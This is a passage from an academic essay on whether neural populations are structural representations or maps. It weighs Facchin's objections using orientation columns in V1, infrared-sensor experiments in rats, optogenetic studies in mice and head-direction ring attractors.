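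Distance in activity space exists independently of any reader, but much of it has no effect on the vector sum. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the number of ways a medium can vary from the number of ways that matter to the operations performed on it. Eight rates can vary in eight independent ways, but the vector sum responds to only two. Raising the rates of the cells at 0 and 180 degrees by half a unit each changes the population's state, but the two increases cancel in the sum, so the output doesn't change. An experimenter who measured all the distances among the population's states would therefore include many differences that make no difference to this reader's output.

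Artiga and Martínez report that Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) defend structural representations partly through representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by the distances among their states. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that structural similarities carry information that cognitive systems exploit. For the eight cells, exploiting that information would require a reader whose output depends on the distances among their states.

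Such a reader could be a circuit that stores the pattern from before a turn, subtracts it from the pattern afterwards and judges the size of the turn from the straight-line distance between them. With these tuning curves, the distance for a turn of Δ degrees is 4 sin(Δ/2), so turns of 45, 90 and 180 degrees give distances of about 1.5, 2.8 and 4. The same rule works for every starting direction, and the circuit responds to a relation between two population states that represents a relation between two directions. After the exchange of patterns, the circuit would mistake a turn from 0 to 45 degrees for a turn of 180 degrees.

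The shift circuit is more like the bee. The connection from one cell to the next corresponds to a step of 45 degrees, and the circuit updates correctly only because of that match. On Artiga's second definition, it therefore uses relations among its cells, even though it never calculates a distance. It is less clear whether the circuit also has a part that is sensitive to those relations. By the standard Artiga applied to the bee, it would need a further mechanism that responds to the strength of the connections, and a simple shift circuit has none. But Shea's basic requirement is that the relation affect later processing, and the connections do that at every step by determining which pattern comes next. The distinction matters for real brains because the circuits neuroscientists have proposed for tracking an animal's heading work by moving activity from cell to cell.

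## Whether a population is one vehicle or many

A street map is a single sheet of paper, and all its dots exist at the same time. A population of tuned neurons has no obvious equivalent of the sheet. In the earlier example of eight cells whose preferred directions are 45 degrees apart, the cells all exist at once, but their patterns of activity occur one after another. The population can never be in the patterns for 0 and 90 degrees at the same time. Anyone who calls such a population a map has to say whether the map consists of cells, patterns or connections.

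### Facchin's search for a neural map

Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has yet observed a map in a brain. He is arguing against philosophers who think explaining a mental ability means describing the physical mechanism behind it. On their view, a representation has to be a physical part of that mechanism, and its content has to affect what happens. Maps seem suitable because a map's shape is a physical property that also determines what the map shows. But if maps are physical parts, experimenters should be able to find and manipulate them. Thomson and Piccinini claimed in 2018 that experimenters already had. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disputes that claim, like Facchin.

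Facchin uses the four conditions from Gładziejewski that he had earlier applied to detectors: structural similarity, action guidance, use without contact with the target, and error detection. Structural similarity requires the parts of the map to correspond one-to-one to parts of the target, and it has to hold between a single vehicle and its target. Much of the dispute arises because Artiga instead defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain.

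The response of a single V1 cell to a tilted bar fails the similarity condition, which leaves the other three conditions with nothing to apply to. "Response" could mean one spike, a train of spikes or a firing rate, but none of these has parts that match the parts of the bar. The spikes in a train come in an order, but no neuroscientist thinks that the first spike stands for the left end of the bar. Defenders of maps can accept this result, since Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat single responses as parts of maps rather than as maps.

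Mace writes in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that neuroscientists have no settled rule for choosing among spikes, trains and rates, or for deciding when two patterns count as the same. In practice, they smooth spike trains or average over many cells. This makes patterns easier to recognise in another animal but may remove details that matter to the brain.

### One state at a time

Activity spaces look more promising, and Facchin accepts that their structure resembles that of the things the neurons respond to. But he objects that a region of the brain can't be in two states at once. While the animal faces 0 degrees, the pattern for 90 degrees doesn't exist anywhere in the population. Facchin holds that the parts of a physical thing have to exist together, so the states in an activity space can't be parts of one vehicle. Each state could be a vehicle by itself, but the pattern for 90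 degrees doesn't resemble the direction it stands for. The activity space therefore fails the similarity condition, however the brain uses it.

Some philosophers accept that a thing can have parts at different times, although Facchin doubts that their accounts work. The notes of a tune, for example, need not sound together, and a listener recognises the tune by the relations among them. Replay in the hippocampus may be similar. If the delay between two place cells firing stands for the distance between two places, the cells have to fire at different times for that relation to exist.

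Facchin accepts that his objection also excludes inner simulations, and he counts this as a further problem for his opponents. This could equally count against the objection, because it would rule out replay as a map before anyone had tested how rats use it. For most of his argument, Facchin sets aside activity that the brain generates internally, because it is hard to tell what that activity stands for. This is less of a problem for replay, since experimenters can find each cell's preferred place while the rat is running. Facchin also allows that neural maps might still be found in internally generated activity.

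Shea avoids requiring a single vehicle by defining a structural representation as a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for. One of Facchin's two answers comes from Cummins, who pointed out that a dot on a map stands for a town only because it belongs to the map, so the whole has to come before the parts. This fits dots better than place cells, because most place cells have their own link to a place.

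Facchin's other answer is that a collection is a set, and sets are abstract. A mechanism can't contain an abstract object, though it can contain neurons and spikes.

This takes "collection" too literally. The four strokes of a car engine never happen together in one cylinder, and the set of four strokes is as abstract as any other set. But each stroke is a physical event, and the engine runs only if the strokes come in the right order. Similarly, a definition can mention several vehicles without implying that their set is an extra component of the brain. Artiga's definition identifies the representation with the mechanism, which is concrete. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* quotes another of Shea's definitions, which uses "complex representation" instead of "collection".

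The timing objection still has some force, because a state that isn't occurring can't affect anything now. The distance between the patterns for 0 and 90 degrees can influence what an animal does only if something in the brain preserves it. A stored copy of the earlier pattern would be enough. For example, a circuit that judges a turn by subtracting the old pattern from the new one has to keep a trace of the old pattern elsewhere, so both exist during the comparison. The rest of the activity space doesn't have to exist at that moment.

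Wiring could also preserve the relations. The connections that take a population from one state to the next all exist at once, whichever state the population is in. Similarly, a satellite navigation system shows one stretch of road at a time while keeping the whole road network in memory.

Facchin replies that each connection in a neural network usually helps to store many things, and each thing is spread over many connections, so connections don't correspond one-to-one to anything. This fairly describes a network that has learned thousands of unrelated facts, but not the shift circuit, where each connection corresponds to one step of 45 degrees. Head-direction cells offer some of the best evidence on whether brains contain circuits like that.

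### Cells that respond to several things

A map could instead consist of the cells themselves, which do exist together. Facchin grants that the co-activation of place cells can affect behaviour, unlike the positions of cells in the tissue. But he objects that most neurons respond to more than one thing. Such a cell is like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome. Cells in MT, for example, respond to an object's speed, size, depth and position on the retina as well as its direction. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events.

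One such dot doesn't ruin a map, but Facchin argues that a map can't consist almost entirely of them. He also doesn't think the overlaps are mere imperfections. He cites evidence that as the motor cortex develops after birth, more of its sites come to represent more than one limb, while control of movement improves. If the one-to-one correspondence were guiding action, that control should have got worse.

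The overlaps also make it hard to say what a link between two cells represents. Suppose two linked place cells also respond to odours. The link might represent the nearness of two places or a relation between two odours, and the correspondence alone doesn't determine which. If it represents both, it is inaccurate whenever the places are close but the odours aren't related in that way, even if the rat finds its food. If it represents only that either the places are close or the odours are related, its content is too vague to explain much.

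Shea's theory has an answer, because the rat's task also helps determine what the link represents. If the rat is choosing a short route, the link represents distance. Facchin considers a related proposal, based on Dretske's work, that learning gives each neuron the function of representing one thing. He replies that learning never stops, and gives the example of people adapting to goggles that turn the world upside down. But a function that changes over the years can still be definite at any given time.

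There is also a more general reply, which is that the population's states, and not its cells, correspond to things in the world. Suppose that two cells respond to both the speed of an object and its distance from the animal:

| Object | Cell A | Cell B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and near | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Slow and far | 25 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Fast and near | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
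| Fast and far | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

When cell A fires at 25 spikes per second, the object could be slow and far or fast and near. Cell B is also ambiguous at 20. But each of the four combinations of speed and distance produces a different pair of rates. The sum of the rates depends only on speed and the difference only on distance, so a weighted sum of the two rates, with fixed weights for each property, is enough to recover either one. The four states also form a square in activity space. Changing one property moves the state by about 7.1 spikes per second, and changing both moves it by 10.

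The many-targets objection therefore fails against population states, but according to the timing objection, those states never coexist. The cells do coexist, but they don't correspond one-to-one to things. Facchin's two objections work better together than separately, because one applies to the cells and the other to the states.

Wiring can also solve this problem. An input that raises cell A by 5 and lowers cell B by 5 changes "near" to "far" whether the object is slow or fast. The connections that deliver this input are always present and correspond to a single change in the world, even though neither cell stands for distance.

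### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say that cells like A and B have mixed selectivity. Much of the current interest in them goes back to Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that the mixing is useful. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In one task the monkeys recognised the sequence, and in the other they reproduced it with eye movements. After cancelling each cell's average preference for one task over the other, the researchers could still tell from the population's activity which task the monkey was doing.

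That is possible only if some of the mixing is nonlinear. Cells A and B mix their variables linearly, since a change in distance changes each cell's rate by the same amount at either speed. Suppose an animal should approach objects that are slow and near or fast and far, and avoid the other two combinations. No weighted sum of A and B can separate the two groups, because cell A's rates add up to 50 for each group and cell B's add up to 40.

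Another cell, C, might fire at 10 for fast, far objects and otherwise be silent. Its rate minus cell A's would be −20 for both kinds of object the animal should approach and −25 for both kinds it should avoid. Cell C mixes the variables nonlinearly, because distance affects it only when the object is fast. Rigotti and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing spread the monkeys' population states over many dimensions, which allows a simple reader to make many such distinctions. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

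However, cell C also distorts the square. A change in distance still moves the state by 7.1 for a slow object, but now by 12.2 for a fast one. If every combination of speed and distance had its own cell, all with the same peak rate, every state would be equally far from every other. The population would then be a list of detectors for combinations, and distances in its activity space would not distinguish a small change in speed or distance from a large one. More nonlinear mixing tends to make a population more flexible but less like a map.

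Later studies have looked for a balance between the two. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi and colleagues (2020) trained a decoder on some conditions and tested it on others, as one might train a decoder to tell near from far with slow objects and then test it with fast ones. In monkeys, the decoder generalized in this way for several variables, although the population states still had many dimensions. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in surgical patients and found this kind of geometry in the hippocampus after the patients had learned to infer the right answers. An orderly activity space can therefore accompany success at a task, but neither study altered the geometry to see whether performance would suffer.

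### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers often study this geometry with representational similarity analysis. They measure a population's activity for each of several stimuli, calculate the distance between every pair of states and put the distances in a matrix. For cells A and B, without cell C, the matrix is:

| | Slow, near | Slow, far | Fast, near | Fast, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
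| Slow, near | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Slow, far | 7.1 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Fast, near | 7.1 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Fast, far | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

The researchers can then compare the matrix with one from another brain region, another species, an artificial network or people's judgements of similarity. The method also works with brain scans, which measure small blocks of tissue instead of single cells.

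*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the matrix leaves out the roles of individual neurons. A population with one cell for speed and another for distance, each of which changes its rate by 7.1, would have the same matrix as A and B. If the noise is the same in every direction of activity space, the matrix captures the information that any weighted sum of the neurons could recover, but it doesn't show which weighted sum, if any, downstream neurons use.

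Similar entries can also have different causes. In an example Facchin bases on work by Davis and Poldrack (2013), a smiling face and a puppy may produce similar patterns because the brain represents them as alike, or because both prompt the same pleasant reaction. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues report in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the method has led to contradictory findings, especially when researchers compare primate vision with artificial networks.

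Even a perfect matrix would not be a neural map, because it isn't in the brain. An experimenter calculates it from states that occurred at different times and leaves out where and when the neurons fired. Facchin adds that, in the theory behind the method, each point in the space is a representation, while the space as a whole is not.

Facchin cites Roskies (2021) for the reply that such constructions can serve as proxies for the real vehicles. He agrees that they reveal something about neural activity but denies that this makes the activity space a vehicle. He seems right on both points. A table of distances between towns is good evidence about where the towns are, but it isn't a road network. Likewise, the matrix is evidence that a population's states stand in certain relations, but a further experiment is needed to show whether anything in the brain depends on those relations.

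### Four kinds of structural representation

In later work, Facchin argues that philosophers have used the term "structural representation" for four different things:

| Name | What has a structure like the target's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of a single vehicle | A street map |
| Structural simulation | The steps from one computational state to another | A program that subtracts each sale from a shop's stock |
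| Structural space | The range of states that a graded detector can take | The possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer |
| Structural dynamics | The order and timing of a detector's states | A garage-door sensor that switches on and off as things pass |

He now says his argument about unobserved maps applies only to structural maps. He also withdraws his earlier claim that some detectors meet Gładziejewski's four conditions, since no single state of a detector has a structure like its target's.

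On this classification, the patterns of the eight direction cells form a structural space. If the shift circuit computes the animal's new direction from the old one, it also performs a structural simulation, because the steps between its states match turns of the head. Neither is a structural map in Facchin's narrow sense, but both can meet the broader definition, which allows a map to consist of several vehicles.

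The number of vehicles therefore doesn't determine whether a population is a map in that broader sense, but it does affect how to do an intervention test. For the shift circuit, an experimenter should change the connections between cells without changing each cell's preferred direction. For the circuit that judges a turn by comparing two patterns, the experimenter has to change the distances between the patterns, which means changing how at least some individual cells respond.

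## Orientation columns: whether position on the cortex is used

### Columns and pinwheels

When Hubel and Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down into a cat's visual cortex, the cells along its path preferred nearly the same orientation. When they pushed it in at a slant, the preferred orientation changed in small steps as the electrode advanced. They concluded that V1 consists of columns, each running from the surface of the cortex to its lowest layer and containing cells with similar preferred orientations. They later found that in monkeys about a millimetre of cortex usually covers the full range of orientations.

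An electrode samples only one line through the tissue. Later researchers photographed the whole surface, which reveals activity because active cortex reflects slightly less light. Bonhoeffer and Grinvald (1991), in *Iso-orientation domains in cat visual cortex are arranged in pinwheel-like patterns*, found that columns with different preferred orientations meet at points, like the vanes of a toy pinwheel. A small circle around one of these points crosses each orientation once.

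The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini regards cortical layouts of this kind as structural representations. He describes V1 as a large map of the visual field with smaller maps of other features inside it, and notes that "nearby columns contain neurons that are tuned to similar orientations" (2020, quoted by Facchin in *Neural Representations Unobserved*). On this view, distance in the tissue corresponds to difference in orientation.

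Distance on the cortex corresponds only loosely to difference in preferred orientation. In an idealised pinwheel, a cell's preferred orientation is half its angle around the centre. Two cells on opposite sides of the centre, each 0.05 millimetres from it, are 0.1 millimetres apart and prefer orientations at right angles. Two cells in the same direction from the centre, at distances of 0.05 and 0.25 millimetres, are twice as far apart but prefer the same orientation. V1 also contains many pinwheels, so cells several millimetres apart can have the same preference.

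V1 therefore doesn't meet Artiga's definition of a structural correspondence, which requires that cells be close together if and only if they prefer similar orientations. Facchin's definition requires only that cells which are close together prefer similar orientations, and V1 nearly meets it, except around the pinwheel centres. A defender of Piccinini could also choose a better relation, such as the angle between two cells measured from the centre of their pinwheel. In an idealised pinwheel, this angle is exactly twice the difference between the cells' preferred orientations. But the correspondence makes V1 a map only if something in the brain depends on it.

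### Moving the cells and saving wire

Like Artiga, Facchin argues that moving the cells while keeping their inputs and outputs would make no difference to an animal. A neuron affects behaviour through its sensitivity to stimuli, its baseline firing rate and its connections, and moving it changes none of these if its connections stay the same. Location was also irrelevant in this way for the sheet of cells that Nirshberg and Shapiro rearranged into a row.

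In a real brain, longer fibres would delay some signals, so a fair test would also have to keep the delays the same. With that addition, the argument seems right, but it leaves open why cats and monkeys have columns.

One explanation for the orderly arrangement of orientation columns is that it saves wiring, for which Artiga cites Durbin and Mitchison (1990). Suppose eight cells have evenly spaced preferred orientations, and each is connected to the two cells whose preferences are closest to its own. If the cells sit in a row in order of preference, 0.05 millimetres apart, the eight connections total 0.7 millimetres. Alternating cells from the two halves of the range raises the total to 1.2 millimetres. Bending the ordered row into a ring lowers it to 0.4 millimetres, because the first and last cells become neighbours. A pinwheel therefore keeps this circuit's wiring short, although the circuit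 does the same thing in all three layouts.

Shorter wiring may not fully explain the layout. Facchin cites work by Yarrow and colleagues (2014) suggesting that shorter wiring and topographic layout aren't strongly correlated, and mentions that the layout might instead be a side effect of how the cortex evolved or develops. Horton and Adams (2005) went further, subtitling their paper *The cortical column* "a structure without a function". Part of their evidence came from another kind of column, whose cells respond more to one eye than to the other. Some squirrel monkeys have these columns and others barely have them, with no known difference in how well they see.

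In *Functional imaging with cellular resolution reveals precise micro-architecture in visual cortex*, Ohki and colleagues (2005) measured the activity of individual cells in cats and rats. The cats' cells were arranged in order of preferred orientation, but a rat's cell could have neighbours with any preferred orientation. Neuroscientists call this a salt-and-pepper arrangement, and *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons* describes mouse V1 the same way. Rats and mice can still learn to tell orientations apart.

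This shows that a brain can use orientation-tuned cells without columns, though cats might still use theirs, since a cat's brain might read V1 differently. Rats also have poor eyesight, and columns might matter only for fine vision, but grey squirrels see well, have a large visual cortex, and don't have orientation columns either. Together with the argument about moving cells, this evidence makes it unlikely that, if V1 is a map, distance in the tissue is the relation that makes it one.

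### Rats with infrared sensors

Konstantin Hartmann, Eric Thomson and colleagues came closest to a practical test of layout in *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light* (2016). They fitted rats with four infrared sensors, spaced around the head to cover every direction, and connected each sensor to an electrode in the whisker area of the touch cortex. To earn water, the rats had to find which of several ports was giving off infrared light, which rats can't normally see.

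The rats learned to do this in under four days. They learned faster if the sensors were laid out like the whisker areas in the cortex, so that, for example, a front sensor stimulated the area for the front whiskers. Facchin reports that rats with mismatched layouts eventually did just as well, and concludes that the layout doesn't guide the animals' actions.

A follow-up from the same laboratory gives exact learning times, all for rats with matching layouts. Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, counted the days until a rat chose correctly among four ports 85% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Most of the rats had already learned the task with visible lights:

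| Implant | Earlier training with visible light | Rats | Average days to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch cortex, four sensors | Yes | 15 | 3.8 |
| Touch cortex, one sensor | From an earlier experiment | 4 | 22.3 |
| Visual cortex, four sensors | Yes | 6 | 1.3 |
| Touch cortex, four sensors | No | 3 | 4.3 |
| Visual cortex, four sensors | No | 3 | 4.0 |

The rats could also distinguish ports only 30 degrees apart, with slightly lower accuracy, even though a single light could then activate more than one sensor. They must have been combining the signals, but a weighted vote across the four sites would be enough to do this.

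A matching layout may speed up learning because it lets a rat keep responses it already has. *Augmenting the Senses*, Neuronline's summary of the experiment, reports that the rats at first reacted as if something had touched their faces, by shaking their heads or scratching. Each site was therefore already linked to a place on the face, and perhaps to a turn in that direction. With a mismatched layout, a rat has to replace these responses one at a time. The map view could also explain the faster learning, if the rats already used the relations among the whisker sites and could apply them to infrared light, but the first explanation is simpler.

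The results for visual cortex fit this explanation. Rats with implants there learned fastest, but only if they had already practised with visible lights. The practice seems to have helped by teaching them to respond to activity in that part of the brain.

The experimenters also changed the layout after the rats had learned to use it, and performance dropped at once. When they swapped the left and right sensors, a light on the right made the rats turn left. The rats adapted within a day or two.

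This intervention changed which sensor drove each site, so the site that used to mean "left" now responded to light on the right. Facchin acknowledges this problem in a note. Four separate detectors would fail in the same way, so the failure is not evidence that the sites work as a map.

The swap is slightly better evidence for detectors than for a map based on distance. If every left sensor changed places with its counterpart on the right, the new layout was a mirror image of the old one. Any two sites still stood for directions as far apart as before, yet the rats turned the wrong way.

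A cleaner experiment would compare two other changes. The first would move every sensor's signal one place around the circle. Every site would then have a new direction, but neighbouring directions would stay at neighbouring sites. The second would swap only two neighbouring signals. Two sites would keep their old directions, but some opposite directions would now be side by side. If rats rely on separate links, they should find the first change harder, but if they rely on relations among the sites, they might find the second harder.

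Even a result in favour of relations would not show that rats use distance in the tissue. The four sites differ in their connections as well as their positions, and only the connections can carry a signal to the rest of the brain.

### Connections between similarly tuned cells

The connections in V1 could form a map of orientation even if the layout of the cells does not. In *Functional specificity of local synaptic connections in cortical networks*, Ko and colleagues (2011) recorded how cells in the visual cortex of living mice responded to various images. They then cut slices of the same tissue and tested which of those cells were connected. Cells with the same preferred orientation were connected about twice as often as cells whose preferred orientations were at right angles.

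Later researchers traced the connections with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a dataset that combines the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse with a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Ding and colleagues used this dataset to find that similar cells are more likely to connect, both within V1 and between areas of the visual cortex.

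*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* looked more closely at 19 cells in the same dataset and 570 cells they connect to. Pairs of cells with more similar responses had more synapses between them for a given length of contact between their fibres.

A more orderly layout of preferred orientations doesn't necessarily come with more selective local wiring. According to *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, studies of local connections in cats, which have orientation columns, found no strong bias towards cells with similar preferred orientations, although long-range connections have a moderate bias. Mice lack columns, but their local connections have a weak bias.

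These connections correspond structurally to orientation, but they may correspond better to something else. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* notes that whether two cells connect depends more on how similarly they respond to natural scenes than on whether they prefer similar orientations. The wiring might therefore correspond to which features tend to occur together in the world. For instance, two pieces of the same long contour often appear together and usually have similar orientations.

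One proposal is that such wiring helps V1 predict what the eyes will see next. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* presents a model based on this idea, in which cells with the same preferred orientation are the most likely to connect, and the likelihood falls steadily as their preferences diverge. As in mouse V1, cells in the model that are tuned to a direction of motion also tend to connect with cells that prefer either the same direction or the opposite one.

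If V1 makes predictions in this way, it uses its connections much as the bee uses the link between a colour and nectar. The predictions succeed only if strong connections join features that actually occur together. But the model shows only that a brain built to predict would have this kind of wiring. The wiring could also be a by-product of learning, since cells that often fire together tend to strengthen their connections whether or not the result is useful.

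To find out, someone would have to change the connections without changing what each cell responds to. Changing the connections is easy in a simulation. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes several versions of a model of mouse V1. In some versions, the chance of a connection between two excitatory cells falls by half as the difference between their preferred orientations rises from 0 to 90 degrees, while in others it doesn't depend on preferred orientation. For cells 0.1 millimetres apart, the chance in the first kind of version is about 23% if their preferred orientations match and about 11% if they are at right angles. In the second kind, it is about 17% in both cases.

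Comparing the versions can show how the wiring affects the cells' responses, but not whether an animal would judge orientation worse, because the model has no task to perform. Rewiring may also change the cells' tuning, in the model or in a living brain, because V1 cells get part of their input from one another. An experimenter would have to check that the tuning had not changed.

### Activating chosen cells with light

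Experimenters can now activate individual cells in a living mouse. They give the cells a light-sensitive protein, find out what each cell responds to, and aim a laser at the ones they choose. This is much more precise than the electrodes that shifted monkeys' judgements of motion, which activated clusters of neighbouring cells. It is also the only practical way to activate a group of similarly tuned cells in a mouse, where such cells are scattered among others.

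In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to tell vertical from horizontal gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). They then activated cells that preferred one of the two orientations, and the mice responded as they had learned to respond to gratings of that orientation. Activating enough of these cells also made many other cells with similar preferences fire.

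As with the stimulation of MT, separate votes could produce this change in behaviour, since the mice had only two possible answers. But activity spreads to similar cells through connections, so the votes of the stimulated cells were not entirely independent. It is still unknown whether the mice needed the additional activity. An experimenter could test this by activating the same cells while preventing the spread, and checking whether the mice still gave the right answer.

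Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) came closer to showing that they do need it. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, they trained mice to lick in response to one grating and not to another, and identified an ensemble of cells that regularly fired together when the first grating appeared. Some of these cells could set off the rest, and activating as few as two of them could bring back the whole pattern and improve the mice's performance. Activating cells unrelated to the task made performance worse.

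Two votes among thousands of cells should hardly matter, so this result favours some use of relations. But the relation might mean only that certain cells belong together, like synchrony in the binding problem. A mouse could recall a different pattern for each of two gratings without any relation that represents how much the gratings differ.

Connections between similar cells also don't always make them support one another. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, activated one cell at a time and found that its neighbours usually fired less. The effect was stronger for neighbours with similar tuning. Excitatory cells can have this effect by driving inhibitory ones. *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons* cites a study in which 13 excitatory cells in one mouse made about half their synapses on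 cells that were probably inhibitory.

Competition of this kind could help a mouse distinguish two very similar orientations by making the cells' responses less redundant. In that case, the brain would use how alike the cells are to produce useful responses, even if later areas then counted each response separately.

Oldenburg and colleagues (2024) found that position makes some difference too. In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, they activated groups of cells and measured how other cells responded. Whether the other cells became more or less active depended on both the tuning of the group and how spread out its cells were. This is consistent with the argument about moving cells, because that argument assumes that the connections stay the same, while cells that are close together connect differently from cells that are far apart.

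An experiment on cats separates the two more clearly. In *A novel interface for cortical columnar neuromodulation with multipoint infrared neural stimulation*, researchers used pulses of infrared light to stimulate columns on one side of a cat's brain while showing the cat gratings. On the other side, responses rose in columns with matching preferred orientations and fell in the rest. Columns on opposite sides aren't close together, so the effect must depend on the long fibres between them. The cats were anaesthetised, so the experiment can't show whether the effect helps them see.

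### What the evidence on orientation establishes

Pohl and colleagues use orientation in V1 as one of their main examples of a well-studied neural representation. They sort the evidence by four properties, three of which they define with information theory. Let s be the feature of interest, here orientation; r the response of the neurons; and n some other feature, such as contrast. H measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given":

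sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if someone could work out the orientation from the response, and specificity is high if orientation accounts for most of the changes in the response. Invariance is high if, for a given orientation, changes in contrast make little difference to the response. The fourth property, functionality, means that the brain uses the information.

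Suppose that an edge can have four orientations and two levels of contrast, all equally likely. Each of four cells fires only at its own orientation, weakly at low contrast and strongly at high. Orientation has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the response has 3 because there are eight possible patterns. The response reveals the orientation completely, so sensitivity is 1. Specificity is 2/3, because one of the three bits comes from contrast. Invariance is 0, because once the orientation is fixed, all the remaining variation in the response comes from contrast. Anything reading the response could still ignore contrast by checking only which cell was firing. Pohl and colleagues cite a similar finding for real V1 cells, whose individual responses vary with contrast, although orientation can be read from the whole population independently of contrast.

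Now suppose that we exchange the patterns for two of the orientations. None of the three figures changes, because they depend on how reliably patterns go with orientations and not on which patterns are alike. A list of detectors and a map can therefore have exactly the same scores. The evidence on these properties is strong for V1, but it doesn't bear on the dispute:

| Property | Evidence from V1 | Could the result distinguish a list from a map? |
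|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Decoders can recover orientation from the population | No |
| Specificity | Tuning curves, and clear responses to orientation even at very low contrast | No |
| Invariance | Some cells ignore where the stripes of a grating fall, and preferred orientation stays the same as contrast changes | No |
| Functionality | V1 activity predicts which orientation a monkey will report | Only if the experiment also changes relations among the cells |

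The evidence for functionality is weaker than the other evidence. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, monkeys reported an orientation by moving their eyes, and the activity of single V1 cells predicted the answer better than chance even when the image had no orientation. In another, a neural network predicted monkeys' answers from V1 activity when the same image appeared repeatedly. Random changes in V1 might have caused the different answers. But Pohl and colleagues also cite evidence from another task that activity related to a choice can travel back to early visual areas, so some of the activity that predicts a decision could be an effect of it.

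Pohl and colleagues regard direct interventions as better evidence, although their discussion of V1 doesn't include any. The experiments on mice provide this evidence, because activating orientation-tuned cells changed what the animals did. So V1 very probably has all four properties. They add that nobody yet knows exactly how later processes read orientation from V1, which is what the two sides disagree about.

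A further experiment could address this by changing connections in a living animal. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2016) repeatedly activated groups of V1 cells together in mice, after which activating one cell could set off others in the group. An experimenter could use the same method to strengthen the connections between cells that prefer vertical edges and cells that prefer 45-degree edges, then check that each cell still responded to the same edges. If the brain relies on these connections to judge how similar two edges are, the mouse should treat vertical and 45-degree edges as more alike than before. If later areas only tally the cells' separate responses, its judgements should stay the same.

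## The head-direction ring: whether wiring between cells carries the structure

In V1, the connections between similarly tuned cells might be a by-product of learning. But decades before anyone could examine the connections between head-direction cells, theorists had proposed that these connections maintain a memory of which way the animal is facing and update it as the animal turns. Fruit flies have a small circuit that does this. Researchers have traced its wiring, switched parts of it on and off, and followed its signals to the cells that steer the fly.

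### How a ring attractor works

We can picture the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, wherever they lie in the brain. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, so neighbouring cells keep each other active. Each active cell also inhibits cells all round the ring, which silences those outside the active group. *Coordination through Inhibition* calls these two sets of connections the stabilization circuit. Together they produce a single "bump" of activity, whose position on the ring represents the animal's heading. The network is a continuous attractor, meaning it can hold the bump at any point on the ring without an outside signal.

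Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, describe such networks with one equation per cell:

τ dfₙ/dt = −fₙ + φ( Σₘ Kₘ fₙ₋ₘ )

Here fₙ is the firing rate of cell n, τ sets how slowly rates change, and φ turns a cell's total input into a rate. Kₘ is the strength of the connection between cells m steps apart around the circle. Since K depends only on m, all pairs of cells whose preferred directions differ by, say, 45 degrees have the same connection strength. Connection strength therefore corresponds structurally to the angle between preferred directions.

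An invented network of eight cells, with preferred directions 45 degrees apart, illustrates this. Each cell excites itself and its two neighbours with a weight of 1, and inhibits all eight cells, including itself, with a weight of 1. The net weight K is therefore 0 for a cell and its neighbours and −1 for the other five. The function φ adds a constant drive of 10 and replaces negative totals with zero. In a steady state, each cell's rate is 10 minus the summed rates of the five cells that are not next to it, or zero if that result is negative.

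Suppose the cells at 0, 45 and 90 degrees fire at 5, 10 and 5, and the rest are silent. The cell at 45 has no active cells beyond its neighbours, so it stays at 10. The cells at 0 and 90 each lose 5 to the other, so both stay at 5. The cell at 135 would lose 15, so it stays silent, as do the others. Rates of 3, 10 and 7 also sustain themselves, and so does any pattern in which the outer two rates add up to 10. The bump can therefore sit at 45 degrees, at about 54, or anywhere else on the circle.

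With so few cells, the weights have to be exact. If each cell excited itself with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the bump would slowly settle on the nearest cell's preferred direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* studies how well ring attractors of this size can work.

To follow the animal's turns, the network needs another set of connections that is active only during a turn. In a left turn, each cell sends extra excitation to the next cell on the left. The cell at 90 degrees gets the most, because its neighbour at 45 is the most active. As the 90-degree cell's rate rises, it inhibits the cell at 0 more strongly, and the bump moves left. In a faster turn, the extra excitation is stronger and the bump moves faster.

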